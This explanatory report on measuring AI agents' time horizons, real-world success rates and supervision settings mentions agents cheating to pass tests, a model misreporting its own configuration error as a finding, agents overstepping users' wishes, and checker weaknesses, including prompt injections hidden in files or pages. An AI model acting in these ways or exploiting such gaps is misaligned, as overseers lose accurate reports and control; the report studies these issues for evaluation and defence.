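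The people METR times are also new to the project, so they work more slowly than a company's own developers, who know where everything is. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Suppose the shop's own developer could fix the refund code in one hour, but a freelancer would need four. Under METR's figures, the job counts as a four-hour task. If the shop entered one hour instead, it would probably expect too much of the agent.

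If newcomers are always slower by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. METR calculated in 2025 that even if its horizons were wrong by a constant factor of ten, a given capability would arrive only about two years earlier or later, assuming a doubling time of seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error shifts the date by only one year.

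### Cheating in long runs

An agent may also cheat by getting a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answers in a file. Long tasks give it more opportunities to cheat and give reviewers more steps to read. If METR counted such runs as successes, it would overestimate the models' time horizons, especially for those that cheat most.

To prevent this, METR searches the runs with language models and lists of keywords, and several people then examine the suspicious ones and correct the scores. When it put together the January set, it also rewrote or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. These steps probably deal with the obvious cases. It is harder to judge an agent's ability from a run in which it was caught cheating. Scoring the run as a failure is right for a team that wants to delegate the task, since the work wasn't done. But the agent might have completed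 the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed, in which case the horizon understates its ability.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data.

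Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model, a 25-minute task in this set was barely harder than a three-minute one. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did, by all 12 measures they used.

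The correction matters mostly for older models. It substantially changes the horizons of models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, many of which date from the time of GPT-4, and moves some outside METR's intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't have to be converted into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's numbers therefore seem to be a good ranking of ability even where the conversion into human time is inaccurate.

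More importantly, they warn that the nearly straight line may not continue beyond 30 hours, where the tasks they studied end. If there is another flat stretch, say between one week and five weeks, a slightly better model could get past it and appear to have made enormous progress. A steep stretch could make progress appear to have stopped.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as an exact number, although people differ widely in how long they take. It estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths were overestimated by chance. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Most of the other reasonable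 changes it tried, such as using differently shaped curves, also lowered the recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's timings were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

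The check also found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, leaving out people who gave up or got the answer wrong, many of whom would have needed longer. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. That is about as large as the reduction METR considers likely for noise, so the published figures may be closer to the truth than they would be with only one of the two corrections.

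The trend itself may be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than average experts would need. This would understate the newest models' horizons relative to those of older models, and the real growth would be even faster than measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

### What the trend implies for 2027

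If the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, a year later. With the original seven-month doubling time, it would reach about 130 hours, a little over three weeks. If the current 40-hour figure is too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, the faster trend would give about four or 23 weeks instead of ten, and the horizon would reach ten weeks about four months later or earlier.

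An agent would still fail at these tasks half the time. With the slope from the illustrative example, a model with a 400-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on two-week tasks and 95% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours. A team that merges code without reading it should plan with the 13-hour figure, or a lower one, because METR's real curves have been shallower than the example's.

Faster AI research could shorten the doubling time for task length. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all responded by moving their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Those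 forecasts go far beyond what tests of well-specified software tasks can support.

METR's past data can't show which growth curve is right. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the January results. All four matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, which matters much more than the choice of curve for a team deciding what to delegate today.

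## How agents do on real work inside companies

Work inside a company is often much less tidy than METR's tasks. Suppose the manager of the online shop asks an agent to "make the order page faster before the sale". The request doesn't say how fast the page has to be, or whether phones matter more than the old computers in the warehouse. The agent might store ready-made copies of the page so that it loads sooner. A developer who tried this two years ago found that it sometimes showed customers each other's addresses, but never wrote that down. The manager judges the result by opening the page and deciding whether it is good enough, which nobody could have written a hidden test for.

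Real work is easier than a benchmark in that people can help the agent. An agent that edits the wrong page in a benchmark fails the task, but at a company a developer can point out the mistake and still have the job done an hour later. So a company that publishes success rates has to decide how to count tasks where a person helped.

### Anthropic's success rates by difficulty

In June 2026 Anthropic published success rates for Claude Code sessions at four levels of difficulty: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. An open-ended problem has no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections.

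Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on open-ended problems in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

In an example Anthropic gives from this level, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce AI models. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude looked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found that a single obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

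Nobody knew why the jobs were crashing or how to find out, so the engineer left the method to the agent. But the goal was clear, and anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. With the order page, the goal is open too, because the manager hasn't decided what counts as success. Anthropic's category may contain both kinds of problem, and we can't tell from the 76% how Claude does on each.

The grading has weaknesses too. FeatureArc's agents wrote tests that repeated their own misreadings of a request, and a judge from the same family of models may misread it in the same way. Unlike those tests, the judge can see whether the engineer objected, but an engineer who doesn't object may have missed the mistake, fixed it by hand later, or given up and started again. Some defects also stay hidden for weeks, like the one in pytest that reviewers approved.

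Some of the errors count against Claude. The judge looks for clear success, so doubtful sessions presumably count as failures. If an engineer changes the request halfway through, a good session may also count as one that needed a correction.

If the judge makes the same errors every month, the rise in the rate is more reliable than the rate itself. But the sessions changed over those six months. Engineers learn which requests Claude handles well, which raises the rate, and they give better models harder problems, which lowers it. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term. It also says that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most complex work. That supports the trend, although people who trust an agent more may watch it less closely. Anthropic could test the judge by checking how often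 engineers later had to repair or undo work from sessions the judge had passed.

### What OpenAI's researchers get done without stepping in

OpenAI also uses a model to grade its employees' sessions, but it groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed to do them. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an AI classifier that looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

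That last choice can change the success rate considerably. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are doubtful. If Anthropic counts the doubtful ones as failures, its method gives 40%, while OpenAI's gives 50%.

OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it contains these estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

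| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, but in October most tasks of this length still failed or needed help. The rates are lower than Anthropic's 76%, but the two companies measure different things. How open-ended a problem is doesn't determine how long it takes, so an open-ended problem may take a person 20 minutes while a well-specified one takes all day.

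People's help makes a large difference. In the six months before the September report, OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. That share may well have fallen as the agents improved, but if it still held in October, researchers and agents together would have completed more than 70% of these tasks, twice the rate for agents alone.

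OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition also says that the intern works under human direction, which makes the announcement easier to reconcile with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks.

The type of task seems to matter at least as much as its length. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimates that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Monitoring a run mostly requires noticing when a number goes wrong. Serving code has to be correct and very fast on a great many machines, and an agent may not be able to test it under those conditions.

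Researchers have accordingly changed what they delegate to agents. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by stage of AI research, from deciding what to work on to reporting results. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

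The best evidence that the agents' help is real is that OpenAI researchers asked people for help less often, and this evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, they didn't take those questions to another channel run by people.

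The amount of work that agents do is weaker evidence of how well they do it. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers run up computing bills of $23,000 a day, but failed runs cost money too.

Outsiders know less about what Anthropic delegates to agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

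### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

In the November post on task-length charts, Naam uses the internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam puts the benchmark-based 80% horizon for the leading models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

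Naam estimated the 26.7 hours by converting a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. The post also makes the comparison in two other ways, once with estimates for the same models that produced the internal data and once with *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.

| Benchmark or forecast (80% success) | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
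|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Estimate for the leading models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Naam attributes the gap to benchmark makers needing tasks a program can score, so they choose clear-cut ones and leave out the mess of ordinary work. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or the METR trend would predict. He concludes that forecasters should now rely on data from real use, and criticises Anthropic for not publishing enough of it.

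The ratios of 33 and 41 are the relevant ones for judging how real work differs from benchmarks. The larger ratios are the least useful. The increase from 33 to 133 comes only from replacing the models that OpenAI's researchers used with the best ones available anywhere, which may be fair for forecasting the leading edge of AI but doesn't help compare real work with benchmarks.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times come from people new to the code, whereas an estimate for an OpenAI task may assume a researcher who already knows it. If OpenAI's researchers work four times as fast as newcomers, as the shop's own developer did with the refund code, OpenAI's 12 minutes would be 48 on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about 8. METR's timings may also be off, by a factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's check, which could narrow the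 gap further or widen it again.

Some real tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to their length. The researcher may ask for something impossible, or the agent may lack a password. METR tries to remove such tasks from its set, but a company's records will contain them, and they greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The illustrative agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours. If 15% of its tasks were bound to fail, it would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop to about 29 minutes, while its 50% horizon would only drop to about eight hours. If a quarter of its tasks were bound to fail, it could succeed on at most 75% and would have no 80% horizon.

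OpenAI's success rates show that the horizon's length and growth both depend heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. Fitting METR's formula to the two October rates, with each range of task lengths represented by its middle, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes. The March rates give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures lie far outside the two ranges of task lengths, so they could easily be wrong, but they agree with Naam's observation that the internal horizon grew slowly.

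An uneven mix of tasks would produce the same pattern. If agents do well at monitoring and badly at serving code regardless of task length, then length only weakly predicts success. Even very short tasks would fail fairly often, and the 80% horizon would stay at a few minutes until agents improved at the kinds of work they do worst.

These corrections could account for most of the 33-fold gap, but nobody has measured how large they are. At least one difference works the other way, because researchers don't usually give an agent a job they expect it to fail, which raises the internal success rates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, also says that people remain involved in AI research as some parts of it become automated, and that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration.

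Naam is right that, in practice, OpenAI's agents would finish far fewer than four out of five 27-hour jobs without help. The ratios are much weaker evidence against the METR trend, because they compare tasks that were timed differently, at the level of reliability where a few unavoidable failures matter most. The share of real half-day tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone has also risen quickly.

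### An employee's standard

Epoch AI had models attempt its own staff's work instead of using an automatic score or grading ordinary sessions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, in five categories that include graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background and use the tools themselves. Epoch checked the results against the same requirements it would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely automate the task.

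In October 2026 the best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that models may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones, so 65% doesn't mean two thirds of the job is done. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

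One failure came from a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The program ran and produced results, so a test for working code alone would have passed it. A person had to ask why so many answers were missing to find the mistake.

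The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many samples of its style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the graphic communicated little, whereas Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

Fable 5.1 had already met the standard on another task, making basic charts. Its first attempt is acceptable most of the time, so Epoch now partly automates that step and has removed it from the trial. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, the average will stay low even as models improve, so the number of tasks removed would be a better measure of progress.

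*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. The two models in the title were the highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from which Naam's 26.7 hours derives. Epoch is a small research organisation, and much of its work isn't programming, so a software company might find more tasks that its agents could take over completely.

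### Where success depends on judgement

METR has also started to test work that no program can score. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. That verdict is less harsh if they would also have rejected most proposals from their own colleagues. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a dataset of conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026).

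Claude could find the setting that crashed Anthropic's training jobs by trying each one and watching whether the jobs crashed. Designing an evaluation is hard in a different way, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. Newsroom America notes that this also makes it harder to train models for such work by reinforcement learning.

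Anthropic's experiments show how much models can do once people have set the goal. The company asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

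In another experiment, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom to investigate whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of agents, which proposed and ran all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method didn't work as well on models of the size that Anthropic sells.

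Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, like explaining jokes. To look for early signs, it searched its researchers' sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's next step. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

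Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so 64% doesn't mean Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because both models faced the same 129 situations. But each researcher had already chosen the problem, and the model only had to suggest the next step towards solving it.

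## How much freedom developers give agents while they work

How often people step in while a coding agent works depends partly on which actions its settings let it take without approval. On individual and team plans, Claude Code users had to approve each action by default until August 2026, when Anthropic made automatic mode the default. In that mode, a second AI model checks the actions instead.

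### The settings

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six settings, and other companies' agents have similar ones. These settings fall into five approaches, some of which developers can combine.

| Approach | What the developer has to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Answer a prompt before each edit and most commands | The developer stops reading the prompts |
| Approve some kinds of action | Write rules for what the agent may do | A rule allows more than the developer intended |
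| Isolate the agent | Set up a closed environment and adjust it for new tasks | The agent damages something inside it |
| Use an automatic checker | Answer an occasional prompt | The checker lets a harmful action through |
| Approve everything in advance | Nothing during the run | Nothing stops a harmful action |

Even the strictest setting lets an agent read files without asking, but the agent often stops to ask before editing files or running commands. When Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried GitHub's Copilot with default approvals, the agent stopped nine times in one test and 13 in another. The developer has to stay nearby to answer, so there is little point in handing over a long task.

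Rules reduce the number of prompts, but developers can easily make them too broad. For example, if a rule allows every command starting with "python", an agent can write a Python program that deletes files and then run it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active command-line users had rules of roughly this kind in June, and another 5% allowed any command.

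In an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, an agent can work freely but can reach only certain files and often can't reach the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. For example, if the sandbox blocks the internet, the developer has to allow access before the agent can download a package.

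An automatic checker assesses whether a proposed action fits what the developer asked for. If it blocks the action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. In Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, an action runs at once if a rule allows it, runs in a sandbox if it can, and otherwise goes to the checker.

Copilot has two settings that approve everything in advance. Under Bypass Approvals, the agent still waits when it needs the developer to make a decision (Visual Studio Code, *Explore Agentic Development*). Under Autopilot, it works on its own until the task is complete (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic advises people to use its own version of such a setting only in isolated environments. Administrators can also forbid these settings for everyone in a company at once (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

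### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

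These two trends can occur together because developers partly replace approving each action with interrupting the agent when something goes wrong. Suppose the shop's agent is supposed to be fixing the export button but starts rewriting the invoice code. A developer who approves every edit can decline this one when the prompt appears, while one who has turned the prompts off has to notice the mistake and stop the run.

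Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, though in a different way. Many probably do, but both figures are averages over all sessions, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Not every interruption is a sign of careful supervision, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

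The rise in auto-approval doesn't prove that people learn to trust Claude, either. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start.

The median turn stayed around 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

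Anthropic also studied its API, which other companies use to build their own agents. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Writing a compiler takes too many steps for anyone to approve them all, so people supervise small tasks most closely, even though the results of those are easy to check afterwards.

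Claude provided some of the oversight by asking questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This may have changed, because the automatic mode, now the default, encourages Claude to keep going without asking.

### Whether people hold agents back

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when a new model came out, so people must have been making fuller use of existing models. Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

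The steady growth suggests that the models' abilities weren't the only limit on how long people let them work, but it doesn't show how much unused ability remained. Better models alone could also explain the figures from inside Anthropic, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out during that period.

Anthropic compares the length of Claude Code turns with METR's results and concludes that people give models less freedom than they can handle, which is more than the comparison can support. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic itself warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's is in human time and turn length is the agent's own running time. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task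 in 43 minutes. METR's agents also worked without interruptions, in tests where mistakes had no real consequences.

Business customers who use Claude Code's automatic mode ship about 25% more pull requests. They chose the mode themselves, however, so it may not have caused the increase, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. This is still the closest published figure to a fair test, which would give agents the same tasks with and without approvals and compare the finished work.

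The claim is more convincing for permissions than for decisions. People approve nearly every command an agent asks to run, so most permission prompts only delay the agent. But 32% of interruptions gave Claude technical information it lacked or corrected a mistake, and Claude would have needed that help however much freedom it had.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and classified each one as made by the user or by Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

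A typical session had about four turns, and each of the user's messages led to around ten actions by Claude. Claude took about eight actions per message when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

People who know more about a task delegate more of it. A model rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A bookkeeper who can tell Claude exactly how to record a refund on a half-paid order could rate as an expert without knowing how to program. Claude took about five actions per message from a novice and 12 per message from an expert.

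Agents take more actions for experts than for novices partly because experts do different work. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up the expertise scale came with about 9% more actions. At that rate, agents take about 40% more actions for experts than for novices, compared with 140% more in the unadjusted figures.

Experts also succeeded more often than novices. Novices' sessions had success that Anthropic could verify, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. But the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly may have made the user look less knowledgeable.

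The study leaves out runs in which nobody exchanges messages with Claude, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. People presumably leave more decisions to Claude in those runs, so they probably make less than 70% of planning decisions overall.

### Larger requests and several agents at once

People are asking agents for larger pieces of work, according to OpenAI's data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person. In May 2026, 25.6% of the individual users they sampled made at least one request for more than eight hours of work, up from 2.1% a few months earlier. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes these estimates as only directional. They also measure the work people requested, whether or not the agent completed it.

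Some people run several agents at the same time. During one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more at once, while about two thirds of users elsewhere never ran more than one at a time. On a single day that month, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents each running for 24 hours.

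Cursor reports a similar divide among its users. Of the most active tenth, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of the next 40%. Cursor ranks users by how much text the models process for them. Running more agents increases that amount, so part of the difference comes from how Cursor defines the groups.

A person with five agents running can't carefully approve every command from each of them.

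### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's engineers reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97% in August.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic checker, whose approvals can't be explained by boredom, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives in real use. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they do read some things closely. But a plan is also more likely to need changing than a command that runs the tests.

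Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But most testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they approved it. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their own work. They were also working in a test environment where a deleted database would have harmed nobody, and developers may read more carefully when the project is their own.

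Frequent permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off. In Anthropic's August data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with all permissions bypassed. So a strict default can leave some agents less supervised than a more lenient one would.

### Evidence for and against automatic checking

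An automatic checker can greatly reduce approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, 9,280 of which stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The checker reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

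In Anthropic's experiment, the checker also blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the checker would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

Those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to recognise. Anthropic had tested an earlier version of its checker on 52 actions from its own employees' sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what they wanted. The checker missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. The checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says that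 switching to the checker is arguably a step backward for someone who already reads every command carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own settings, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where an agent's mistake is more likely to be serious.

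An attacker could also hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to test this, tried 720 such attacks, and none succeeded against three Claude models running with the checker. But with permissions bypassed, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks on their own, so the result shows little about how much the checker adds.

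In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that a checker is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests. If the download program also steals data, the command still looks like ordinary setup, and Willison doubts that any checker could recognise the attack.

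A checker can also stop enforcing a developer's instruction. If the developer writes "don't push" in the conversation, Claude Code's checker will block attempts to send code to the shared project. But the checker rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so it can miss the instruction once the harness has condensed the conversation. A rule in the settings doesn't have this weakness, and Claude Code enforces it even when the developer has bypassed permissions.

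Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. If the shop gives its agent a database of invented customers, the agent can't leak a real address, even if the checker makes a mistake.

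## Who checks the code before it is merged

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of their value. Reviewers, however, have to read all the added code, whatever its value.

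### More code than people can read

Suppose each engineer on a team used to merge 200 lines a day and spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code. That left 18 seconds for each line. If everyone now merges 1,600 lines a day and still reviews for an hour, each line gets just over two seconds, which is enough to read most lines but not to work out what they affect elsewhere. To spend 18 seconds on each line again, each engineer would have to review for eight hours a day.

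Anthropic (2026) says the number of changes it merged grew from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Willison (2026) guesses in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that much of the increase came from the stronger Fable and Mythos models.

Other companies have seen smaller increases. *The Greenfield Privilege*, an essay by a developer who reviews code for a team, cites figures from the analytics company Faros on 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review time rose by 91%.

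*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by the industry publication LeadDev. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from the finding that human reviewers can't keep up.

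Among respondents from these organisations, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand what a change is meant to do without following every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which is roughly what one would expect when reviewers have two seconds per line.

### How automated review works

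Anthropic sells a review tool that it also runs on nearly all of its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explains that the tool starts several agents when someone opens a pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, check each suspected bug to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The pull request's author receives one summary and a comment on each line where the tool found a problem. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

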